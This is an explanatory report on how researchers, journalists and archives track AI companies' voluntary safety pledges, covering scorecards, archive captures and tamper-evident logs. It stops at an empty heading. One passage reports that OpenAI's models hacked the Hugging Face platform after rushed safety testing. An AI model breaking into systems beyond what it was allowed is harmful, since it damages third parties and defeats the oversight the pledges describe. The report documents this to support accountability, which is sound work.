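# Public tracking of voluntary AI safety commitments through archives and crowd verification

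## What have AI companies promised, and which promises can outsiders check?

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company about its own conduct that no law required at the time. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, have made many safety pledges. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect those models from theft, tell the public about their limits, and in extreme cases not release a model at all. Governments collected and announced most of these promises but mostly left nobody in charge of checking them. Outside researchers, journalists and campaigners have taken on that work. They save copies of the promises, compare them with what the companies publish and do, and maintain public records of the results, called trackers.

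How much outsiders can find out depends heavily on what a company promised. Anyone with a web browser can check some pledges in a minute, but others concern events inside a company that leave no public trace.

### The promises

The oldest set dates from July 2023, when President Biden's White House announced commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, which brought the total to 16. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, go through the eight commitments, which in short are these:

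1. Red-team models, meaning that people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
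5. Develop ways to tell whether AI made a piece of audio or an image.
6. Report publicly on what models can do, where they fail, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. That seemed likely to happen soon, because the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) came with news that the administration was preparing an executive order and planned to seek bipartisan legislation. The executive order was rescinded after Biden left office, but the companies' promises still stand. Only the sixth commitment commits companies to publish information, so a company could fully keep its promises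 on weight security or information sharing without the public learning of it. Wang and colleagues also point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did.

Sixteen organisations signed a second set of commitments on 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Nine of them are also on the White House list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the other seven, only Elon Musk's xAI is American. The rest are Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats much of the 2023 list as "current best practices". It also adds a commitment for each signatory to publish "a safety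 framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous AI capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Seoul text is fairly exact about what a framework should contain. The company sets thresholds, meaning levels of risk it would consider intolerable without countermeasures. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them. It also describes the safeguards that will keep risk under each threshold and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches one anyway. A hypothetical company might set a threshold at a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon.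 If tests showed that a new model could do this, the company would add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If no safeguard brought the risk back under the threshold, the last resort in the Seoul text would apply, under which signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The commitments also let signatories change their approach over time, provided that they say so publicly and give reasons. Signatories also promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. In California, a 2025 state law known as SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the law's implementation.

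The latest of the three big agreements is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. (The first four have now signed all three agreements.) Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, and Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The document is very short. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that a company building frontier models, the most advanced ones, should have:

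- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

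Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord formalised industry self-regulation and referred only vaguely to possible future laws.

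It also lacked dates at first. A task force later supplied them. Trump had announced it on 4 October, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The White House published the agreed deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The December list also names SpaceX where the September reports named xAI, so a tracker with one row per company has to work out which of the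 two is responsible for which commitments.

Companies make pledges like these because they can choose their own methods, face no penalty for breaking their word, and look responsible whether or not they change anything. Governments accept them because pledges are quick to obtain and don't require legislation. That mattered a lot in 2026, when Congress was at an impasse over AI and the president opposed federal legislation on it.

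### What an outsider can observe

When outsiders check a pledge, its subject (weapons, privacy, cybersecurity) matters less than where the evidence is. The promises above fall into four kinds on that basis.

| What the company promised | A real example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | Seoul 2024: a safety framework with thresholds and an explanation of how the company chose them | The document |
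| Something appears by a date | 2026 accord deadlines: announce a roadmap for safety controls by 31 December 2026 | The document, and proof of the day it appeared |
| People in the company follow a practice | White House 2023: only relevant staff can reach the model weights | Access logs, security systems, interviews with staff |
| The company will act in a certain way if a condition arises | Seoul 2024: no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Test results, the threshold in force at the time, and the record of the decision |

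Outsiders can easily check whether a document exists. They can open a company's framework and look for the thresholds, the explanation and the examples. They learn little from this about whether the thresholds are sensible, or whether anybody at the company consults them.

To check whether a company met a deadline, an outsider needs a copy of the relevant web page saved at the time, because a page that is online today may have been published last week. A deadline can also make a pledge look more checkable than it is. Of the five items on the December list, the companies have to announce only the roadmap. A company could hire its auditor on 30 December or 30 January without having to tell anyone outside the government. The same is true of the internal team, the minimum standards and the board meeting.

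Outsiders cannot tell from public pages whether a company follows an internal practice, such as securing its model weights. Wang and colleagues searched for public documentation of how the 16 White House signatories protect their weights and found nothing sufficient for 11 of them. Those companies may neglect weight security, or they may equally protect their weights well and keep the details private, which is defensible when the details would help a thief. A detailed public statement doesn't prove much either. If a company writes that only a small group of staff can access its weights, outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether it is true or still current.

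Outsiders can rarely confirm from a distance that a company follows a practice, but they occasionally learn that it did not. *The New York Times* obtained OpenAI emails about the months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball's account of the *Times* story, executives had pushed for faster model testing, and the testing went ahead without proper security checks. This evidence came from a leak and could not have been found on OpenAI's website.

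Conditional pledges are even harder to check, because an outsider has to establish both that the condition arose and that the company then did what it promised. In Seoul, for example, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above the threshold. When a company releases a new model, the model may never have come near the threshold, it may have crossed the threshold before safeguards brought the risk back down, or it may have crossed the threshold and been released with inadequate safeguards. Only the last case breaks the promise, but outsiders see the same thing in all three, a new model on sale. If the company releases nothing, it may be keeping its promise, or the model may not be ready. A company could also break the promise by developing a model that nobody outside has heard of.

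Companies publish some of the relevant evidence, mainly in system cards, which accompany a model and report its tests and safeguards. But the company that made the promise also set the threshold, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and chose which results to publish. A footnote to the Seoul text reads "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to do so. Companies can also revise their frameworks, so a company that sees a model approaching a threshold can move the threshold, explain why in a public update, and still comply with the wording of what it signed.

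Most conditional pledges have probably never been triggered. Until a company meets the condition, it has neither kept nor broken the promise, so a tracker that marks the pledge "kept" credits the company for something it has not done.

### The five steps of tracking

Tracking any kind of pledge takes five steps: keeping the text, interpreting it, gathering evidence, publishing a finding, and attaching a consequence to the finding. Different people often do different steps, and a failure at an early step usually undermines the later ones.

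Keeping the text of these commitments has already proved awkward. Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social, and the White House published the December deadlines through an account on X. Neither platform was built as a public archive. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, holds a plain-text copy of the Seoul commitments, but the copy was collected on 22 September 2024, four months after the announcement, and carries a warning that footnotes may be missing and that the official text may have changed since. US officials and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026, but the government kept it private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*), so outsiders have no text to keep.

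Much of the disagreement starts with how to interpret the commitments. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments as written give no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough, so they broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a narrow yes-or-no question. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, one of which is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. That question is narrower than the original commitment but still requires a good deal of judgement. The scope of the 2023 pledges is also disputable. The July version covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. This covers practically every major model since if "current" means July 2023, but only models that beat everything else on the market if the frontier moves with each new release. In September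 2023 the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which helps, but a tracker still has to decide which version applies to the first seven signatories.

The 2026 accord similarly leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. The complaint is right, although Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and stands to gain from stricter rules. If an auditor helped to design the controls under review, for example, the accord gives no basis for deciding whether the audit is independent. Companies also continue to make vaguer promises. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House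 Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, quotes from them a promise of models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is hard to think of evidence that would clearly show a company had broken that promise.

Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, leaving out leaks and press reports, so that each company would control its own score. This rule is fair between companies, but it would exclude the leaked OpenAI emails. Finding the evidence is also laborious because companies often retire old documents or bury them deep in their websites.

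A published finding should include the wording of the pledge, the evidence and the reasoning, so that the company can respond and readers can disagree. "Cannot tell" should be an available verdict, because it will often be the only honest one for internal practices and conditional pledges.

Trackers cannot impose consequences on their own. LaCasse wrote that nobody knows what will happen, if anything, to a company that misses the accord's deadlines. LaCasse still called the deadlines binding, while Stan described the pledges as voluntary, which is more accurate without a penalty. Any consequence has to come from someone who reads the trackers' findings and has power over the company, such as a large customer, an investor, a regulator or its own staff.

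## How do web archives show that a company changed a pledge, and how far can the record be trusted?

Companies often rewrite or remove their web pages, so anyone who wants to show that a pledge has changed needs a copy of the old wording saved by someone other than the company. Web archives supply dated copies of pages and documents, called captures. Two captures with different wording usually show that a text changed and roughly when. They are much weaker evidence of why the company changed it or whether its conduct also changed. Archives also have gaps, some of them in the places where companies and governments now publish AI pledges.

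### How a comparison dates a change

A crawler is a program that requests a web page at intervals, as a browser would, and stores whatever the server sends back, along with the time. Other software strips out the menus and layout and compares the remaining text with the text from the previous visit. If the text has changed, a person has to read both versions and decide whether the difference matters. Most changes are minor, such as corrected typos and renamed headings.

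Suppose that a company's page carries a promise about safety tests, and that an archive captures the page once a week at noon:

| Capture | Wording on the page |
|---|---|
| 3 March | "We will publish safety test results before every major release" |
| 10 March | The same |
| 17 March | "We aim to publish safety test results for major releases" |
| 24 March | The same as on 17 March |

The company changed the wording between noon on 10 March and noon on 17 March, and the archive cannot narrow the date further. Suppose the company released a model on 14 March without any test results. If it edited the page on the 15th, it broke its promise, but if it made the edit on the 13th, it dropped the promise a day before it would have broken it, which looks bad but is a different accusation. Captures every twelve hours would cut the window from a week to half a day and would very probably show whether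 the edit came before the release. They would also record temporary changes that weekly captures miss, such as a sentence softened on 11 March and restored on 15 March.

The order of events matters in real cases too. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy and no longer had to withstand theft by employees with certain kinds of access to its model weights. About a week later it announced that it had put that level of protection in place for a new model. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy and had posted a comparison of the two texts, so readers could establish the sequence without an archive. Where a company keeps no such log, archived captures are the only way to reconstruct the order.

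Many pages carry a "last updated" line, which helps, but the company writes that line. Archived captures can be used to check it. If a page captured on 17 March is labelled "last updated 5 March" but contains a sentence that was missing from a 10 March capture, the label is wrong.

Software can find differences far more easily than anyone can interpret them. The 2023 White House commitments exist in two official versions. The earlier is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The later, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), adds that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles" in developing AI. A comparison tool would flag the added sentence in a second, but a person has to work out whether it means that Nvidia, which signed the September version and mainly makes chips, owes the public less than OpenAI does.

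### Who keeps the copies

The best-known archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that has collected web pages since 1996. Anyone can enter a page's address, pick a date and see the page as the crawler saved it. Users can also ask the service to save a page immediately, and a built-in tool highlights the differences between two captures. By the Internet Archive's count, more than 100 news articles a month cite or rely on pages it has preserved.

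The Wayback Machine was built to cover the whole web, so it doesn't capture pages on a schedule that suits a tracker. It may capture a company's home page many times a day and an obscure policy page a few times a year. The White House accord requires companies to announce their safety roadmaps by 31 December 2026. A tracker checking that deadline should arrange its own captures for that evening and account for the time zone, because Wayback timestamps use Coordinated Universal Time. A page captured in California at 7 p.m. on 31 December is stamped 3 a.m. on 1 January.

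Open Terms Archive is free software for closely tracking a short list of documents. Several organisations use it to follow the terms of online services, and the European Commission has run its own copy since December 2023. Its generative AI collection began on 11 November 2025 and covers 56 documents from 12 services, which a server in Bremen checks twice a day. The project's machine-readable index lists 11 services for the same 56 documents. The team behind the University of Bremen's Platform Governance Archive maintains the collection and writes briefings on its findings, including one on a change to Anthropic's privacy policy.

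An older collection on the same subject goes back to 26 September 2023. The Sciences Po Law School Clinic in France started it as a research project, and volunteers took it over when the project ended. It now covers 141 documents from 48 services. Researchers can download the results in bulk. For example, Open Terms Archive's *GenAI — November 25, 2024 dataset* (2024) contains every version of 19 providers' contractual documents that was online during a 13-month period, each in its own text file.

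Open Terms Archive keeps two copies of everything in separate stores. Snapshots are the pages as the server delivered them, and versions are the readable text that the software extracted from them. Extraction goes wrong fairly often, typically because a company has redesigned its site and the software picks up the wrong part of the page. Someone can then fix the extraction rule and extract the text again from the snapshot.

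Open Terms Archive's main drawback for tracking AI safety pledges is its choice of documents. It set up its generative-AI collection to study how providers "regulate the use of their products", which mostly means terms of service, privacy policies and usage rules. Nothing in the collection's public description indicates that its 56 documents include safety frameworks. Somebody could add them, since the software works on any public page and the project invites contributions.

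Other trackers do aim to cover safety frameworks. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that lets anyone browse its archive and charges for alerts, lists them among the documents it follows across 59 AI platforms. It acknowledges that its coverage is patchy. Its entry for Google DeepMind, for example, has one document, no extracted provisions and the label "monitoring pending". It did record that xAI renamed itself "SpaceXSI" in its terms of service in October 2026. That change bears on the White House accord because it is a clue to whether the SpaceX on the December list inherits xAI's promises. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, also tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and what it regards as breaches of them, on a dashboard named Watchtower, according to its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

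### The commitments that vanished from Anthropic's website

The clearest documented case of an AI pledge being removed from a company's website is from March 2025, when the Midas Project noticed that an Anthropic page no longer included the 2023 White House commitments and reported this in a series of posts on X. Anthropic had set up the page, first named "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" and later "Transparency Hub", to show how it was fulfilling its promises. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing material included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Separate commitments on AI-generated sexual images remained in place.

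The timing made the change look suspicious, because President Trump had taken office six weeks earlier and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and several technology companies were removing language about diversity from their websites. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the same thread on X, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion". He added that Anthropic was working on a fix and still followed the White House commitments.

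Anthropic hosts a PDF of the page as it stood on 28 August 2025, which includes the commitments again, as the fourth of eight items. Anthropic therefore restored them at some point in the 175 days after the People of Color in Tech article, and finding out when would require captures from the months in between.

Midas was right about the text, and Clark never disputed it. The headline's further claim, that Anthropic removed its *commitments*, is weaker. Anthropic made those promises publicly in July 2023, and a company doesn't withdraw from an agreement by leaving it off a list, especially when a co-founder reaffirms it within days. It is harder to tell what Anthropic intended, because the captures fit both an accidental omission during the redesign and a deliberate cut that the company reversed once people noticed. The commitments on sexual images, which also came from Biden's White House,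 stayed up, but this is only slight evidence against a political purge because that cause had support in both parties.

Readers in 2025 could learn from the restored entry that Anthropic still counted the 2023 White House commitments among its own, but not which of its practices were supposed to fulfil them. Each section of Anthropic's page ends with a line of "related commitments" that the section is meant to address, and in the August 2025 version none of these lines mentions the White House commitments. The section on testing models for dangerous abilities, for instance, cites an international code of conduct and the Seoul agreements, even though such testing was the first item on the White House list. Anthropic's 23 July 2026 update has the same omission.

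Anthropic now offers archived PDFs of the page, one for each half-year since January 2025. This is more than most companies do, but it is still the publisher's own record, and one copy every six months leaves long gaps. The commitments disappeared from the page during the first half of 2025, so whether a single PDF for that period included them would depend on the day it was made.

### A larger change that the same page barely registered

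In February 2026, Anthropic publicly announced its next big change, a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its central promise from 2023. That promise was to stop training a model and refuse to deploy it if the company couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the decision by arguing that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead, Futurism reported. Archives matter less for detecting an announced change like this than for letting readers see afterwards exactly what the company used to promise.

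The episode also shows how a tracker can watch the wrong page. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic continue upholding these principles* includes a copy of the Transparency Hub that the wiki fetched on 20 March 2026. The page still had its January text then, weeks after the policy had changed. That copy differs from the July 2026 version in several ways, and the most noticeable difference is misleading. The January text listed the policy's danger thresholds as covering "CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and AI systems that do AI research on their own. The July version dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and listed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

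The July version also describes a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other rules. That framework covers all four kinds of weapon. Judging by the page, nuclear risk is now covered in this legally required framework but not in the voluntary policy. The change is worth recording because a company can't drop a legal duty as freely as a pledge, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped worrying about nuclear weapons.

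The sentence closest to the promise that Anthropic gave up did not change. Both versions state that when models reach certain thresholds, "we will implement additional safeguards around security and deployment". The page had never explained what would happen if those safeguards fell short, which is the part that Anthropic dropped in February. The July version mentions that the company updated its policy in February "to reflect our current understanding", but someone who monitored only this page could not have known how much that update changed. A tracker therefore has to capture the policy itself as well as the summary.

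### What became of the White House's own page

The official text of the 2023 commitments has moved from its original address because a new administration takes over whitehouse.gov when a president leaves office. According to the Biden Library's *Archived Websites*, the National Archives put a "frozen" copy of Biden's White House site online at the handover in January 2025. The copy includes both the July and September versions of the commitments. The archivists do not update it or repair broken links.

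The text is therefore preserved for now, but many references to it are unreliable. Papers from 2023 that cite the whitehouse.gov address send readers to a site that a different administration now controls. The same thing happened at previous handovers. In January 2017 the National Archives preserved every page of President Obama's site, and many old links redirected visitors to the archived copy. According to Route Fifty's *WhiteHouse.gov* (2017), however, links to some important documents broke at noon on inauguration day, including the recently issued final report of a national commission on cybersecurity. The report was still available, but only to people who knew where to find it.

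A government archive also depends on the government in power. The Juneau Empire's *The White House frames the past by erasing parts of it*, reprinted from *The New York Times*, reports that pages began disappearing from the White House site soon after Trump's return, including more than the partisan material that every new president removes. Trump also fired the head of the National Archives in February 2025. Nothing suggests that anyone has altered the frozen Biden site, but it would be careless for a tracker to rely on it as the only copy of the commitments.

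### What archives miss

Web pages often disappear, a problem known as link rot. A 2024 Pew Research Center study, cited by the Internet Archive, found that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later. About a quarter of all the pages Pew sampled from those ten years had vanished. A later analysis by Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Internet Archive, found that the Wayback Machine holds copies of roughly 15% of the vanished pages. The policy pages of famous AI companies are surely better preserved than the average page from 2013, but an archived copy may still not exist, and a missing capture is not evidence that the page never existed.

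Archives also often fail to capture text that loads in the browser. Many sites send a nearly empty page plus a script that fetches the text, or put the text in panels that open on a click, and a simple crawler can miss it. For example, a plain-text capture of the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub has the heading "List of Voluntary Commitments" and a sentence introducing the list, but not the list itself. The August 2025 PDF has the titles of the eight commitments but lacks the promised summaries, so the content was probably in panels that were closed when somebody made the copy. A tracker that compared the two automatically would report that Anthropic had abandoned all eight commitments. Before reporting that a company has deleted something, a person should open the live page in a browser and click on everything.

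Login requirements cause similar trouble, because crawlers have no accounts and X often shows little to visitors who haven't signed in. The 2026 accord and its deadlines came out on social networks, so a tracker would do well to save screenshots and the full text of such pledges by hand on the day they appear.

System cards and safety frameworks are often published as PDFs, which need separate attention because a company can replace the file without changing its address. The page around the link looks the same, so a tool that monitors only the page misses the change. A tracker has to download the file on every visit and compare its contents. Even then, text extracted from a PDF tends to be full of stray spaces and broken characters, which a naive comparison counts as changes. Open Terms Archive handles a closely related problem with the risk reports that large online platforms must publish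 under the EU's Digital Services Act. It saves the reports, records later modifications, and notes which platforms have published nothing. The same method would suit system cards.

Some sites block archive crawlers altogether, and many more have done so since late 2025. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine instead of from the publishers' own websites, where publishers can block or charge for access. They usually use robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid, though crawlers can ignore it. *The New York Times* added one of the Internet Archive's crawlers to that file at the end of 2025 and is also "hard blocking" the Archive by refusing its requests. *The Guardian* limits access to its articles but still allows captures of its regional home pages and topic pages, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking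 The Internet Archive*. The *Financial Times* and Reddit block selectively, according to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. In May 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local news outlets limiting the Archive's access, a figure repeated in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

The publishers' fear may be out of proportion. Andrew Deck, one of the Nieman Lab reporters, said that none of the publishers could name an AI company that had taken their work through the Wayback Machine, and that many were acting as a precaution. Still, their worry about unpaid use is reasonable, and the Archive can't easily reassure them because it exists to give everyone access.

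These blocks affect news sites and forums more than the companies' own pages, so they have interfered little with captures of the pledges and more with captures of evidence about whether companies kept them. For example, the leaked emails about OpenAI's rushed safety checks came out in *The New York Times*, which now blocks the Archive's crawlers. If that article changes or disappears, trackers that cited it may have no public copy to cite instead.

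AI companies could block archives too. A site owner can also ask the Internet Archive to exclude a site from the Wayback Machine, which hides old captures along with new ones. Volunteers maintain Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*, which they revised more than 130 times between December 2025 and August 2026. A tracker that only links to the Wayback Machine could therefore lose its evidence at the request of the company it is tracking. It should download the captures it relies on and, ideally, save the page with a second archive.

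### Making a record hard to alter

A tracker that holds its own copies has to show any company it accuses that it didn't edit them. Cryptography offers a three-part way to do this that takes fairly few resources.

A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show whether a saved capture has been altered. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a tracker publishes the hash of a capture today and the capture in two years, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file is the same. Hashes are less useful for detecting changes on live pages, because most pages contain details such as a session code that differ on every visit, so two captures of an unchanged pledge will usually have different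 hashes.

A hash alone doesn't show when a file existed, since the tracker could have computed it recently, so the tracker also needs a trusted timestamp. It sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the two together with its private key and returns the result. The service never sees the file. Anyone can later check the signature and conclude that the file existed by that time. A tracker can use this to show that a roadmap was out before a deadline. Showing that a company missed a deadline is harder, because no timestamp proves that a document didn't exist. At best, a tracker can capture all the places where the company would normally have published it.

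The third part is an append-only log, a public list that the tracker can add entries to but can't quietly remove them from. Without one, a tracker could timestamp a hundred captures and later hide the three that embarrassed a friendly company. The usual design is a hash tree. In a log with eight entries, A to H, the operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs (A with B, C with D and so on) and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating the pairing leaves two hashes, then one, called the root, which the operator signs and publishes. The root depends on every entry, so altering or deleting any of them would change it.

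The operator can prove that entry C is in the log without handing over the whole list. It supplies the hash of D, the joint hash of A and B, and the joint hash of E to H. The checker hashes C, combines the result with each of these in turn, and should arrive at the published root. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so 20 are enough for a million entries. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A similar calculation proves that today's log contains all of last month's entries, unaltered and in the same order. Web browsers have relied on logs of this kind for years to expose fraudulent website certificates.

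A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show different roots to different people. Outsiders can detect this by saving the roots they see and comparing them. Open Terms Archive gets part of this protection by storing its versions in Git, a system programmers use to track changes, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. The project could rewrite its history, but anyone who had downloaded an earlier copy would see that the two no longer matched.

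Hashes, timestamps and logs do not prove who wrote the text. A tracker could type out a fake promise, hash it, timestamp it and log it, and every check would succeed. An encrypted connection assures a visitor that the page comes from the company's server, but it normally gives the visitor no way to prove this to anyone else. A company could solve the problem by digitally signing its policies, but it has little reason to make itself easier to accuse. In practice, the best evidence of authorship is agreement between unconnected archives. If the Wayback Machine, a university in Bremen and a newspaper's screenshot all have the same sentence on the same day, forgery is very hard to believe. The copies should be captured from more than one country, because companies sometimes send different text to visitors in different places.

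### Archived pages in court

A pledge could end up in court if, for example, a regulator argued that a company had deceived its customers by promising tests it never ran. American courts have accepted Wayback Machine pages for more than twenty years, but they generally want a person to vouch for the pages. This is because the authentication rule requires whoever offers an item as evidence to show that it is what they claim it is.

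Two federal appeals courts have approved the use of Wayback Machine captures as evidence, relying on witness testimony. In *United States v. Bansal* (2011), a prosecution witness explained how the Wayback Machine works and how reliable it is. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), the Internet Archive's office manager testified. In *Specht v. Google* (2014), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to admit archived pages that nobody with knowledge of the archive had authenticated. Some trial judges have taken judicial notice of the Wayback Machine's contents, which means accepting them without a witness. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another appeals court rejected this approach because it did not regard a private archive as a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question.

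The Internet Archive's standard affidavit for these cases states that the date on a capture applies to the main file of the page, while images and other parts may come from different days. A Wayback page can therefore combine pieces that never appeared together on the live site. This rarely matters for a pledge in plain text, but it could matter a great deal if the promise was inside an image or in a table that the page loaded separately.

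Since 2017, US federal rules of evidence have also let a qualified person certify a digital copy in writing, usually by confirming that its hash matches the original's. This can remove the need for a witness to testify in person. To make its captures usable in court, a tracker should therefore record who made each one, when, and with what software, and store the hash with it. Once a page is authenticated, a company will struggle to exclude it as hearsay, because American courts let a litigant use an opponent's own statements against it.

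## How do scorecards decide whether AI companies kept their word?

A scorecard grades several companies against the same criteria. Its makers choose the criteria, decide what counts as evidence, and decide how to score a company when they find none. Small differences in these choices can move a company several places in the ranking. The most detailed scorecard of AI pledges so far is Wang and colleagues' October 2025 study of the 2023 White House commitments. It is also one of the easiest to inspect, because they released every judgement with their reasons.

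### From eight commitments to 480 judgements

Wang and colleagues judged 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, making 480 judgements in total. Each indicator is a short extract from the White House text, and each commitment has between two and seven indicators. A company received a yes if it had published enough to show that it did what the extract describes, and a no if the researchers found no such document or found one that fell short.

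The seventh commitment, on research into societal risks, lists several aims in very general terms. It became four indicators:

| Indicator | Example of evidence that earned a yes | Companies with a yes, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company empower its trust and safety teams? | Google builds trust and safety assessments into its preparations for a model launch | 2 |
| Does it advance AI safety research? | Apple publishes papers on AI safety | 12 |
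| Does it take steps to advance privacy? | Amazon publishes research on private text generation | 10 |
| Does it take steps to protect children? | Meta works with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit | 11 |

Some criteria were much harder to satisfy than others. To get a yes on trust and safety, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had resources or authority. OpenAI got a no because it had described a Safety and Security Committee but not a trust and safety team. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, whatever else the company was doing, so Meta got a yes on protecting children even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

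Splitting the commitment into four indicators also left out part of the promise. The commitment's title mentions research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but none of the indicators covers bias. According to the tables in the fuller version by Wang and colleagues, Adobe received no credit for its published fairness research because the scorers didn't count it as safety research.

To find evidence, the researchers first collected each company's model cards, policies, technical reports and blog posts. They then ran a standard query for each company on each indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the sources it returned. They stopped at 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship model on that date.

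Two of the four authors then scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117 to settle on a score. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, which is a little generous because about half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect agreement. They attributed the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies had published. Scores discussed by four people are better than one person's first impression, but a gap of one or two indicators between companies still means very little.

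The companies seem to have had no part in the scoring. Wang and colleagues describe no stage at which a company could see its draft scores and point out documents they had missed. This is a weakness because they themselves complain that companies bury such documents. They compare their findings with an earlier *MIT Technology Review* article, whose reporter asked the seven original signatories what they had done and heard back from six. The reporter found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing and public reporting, which largely matches the scores.

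### The results, and what moves them

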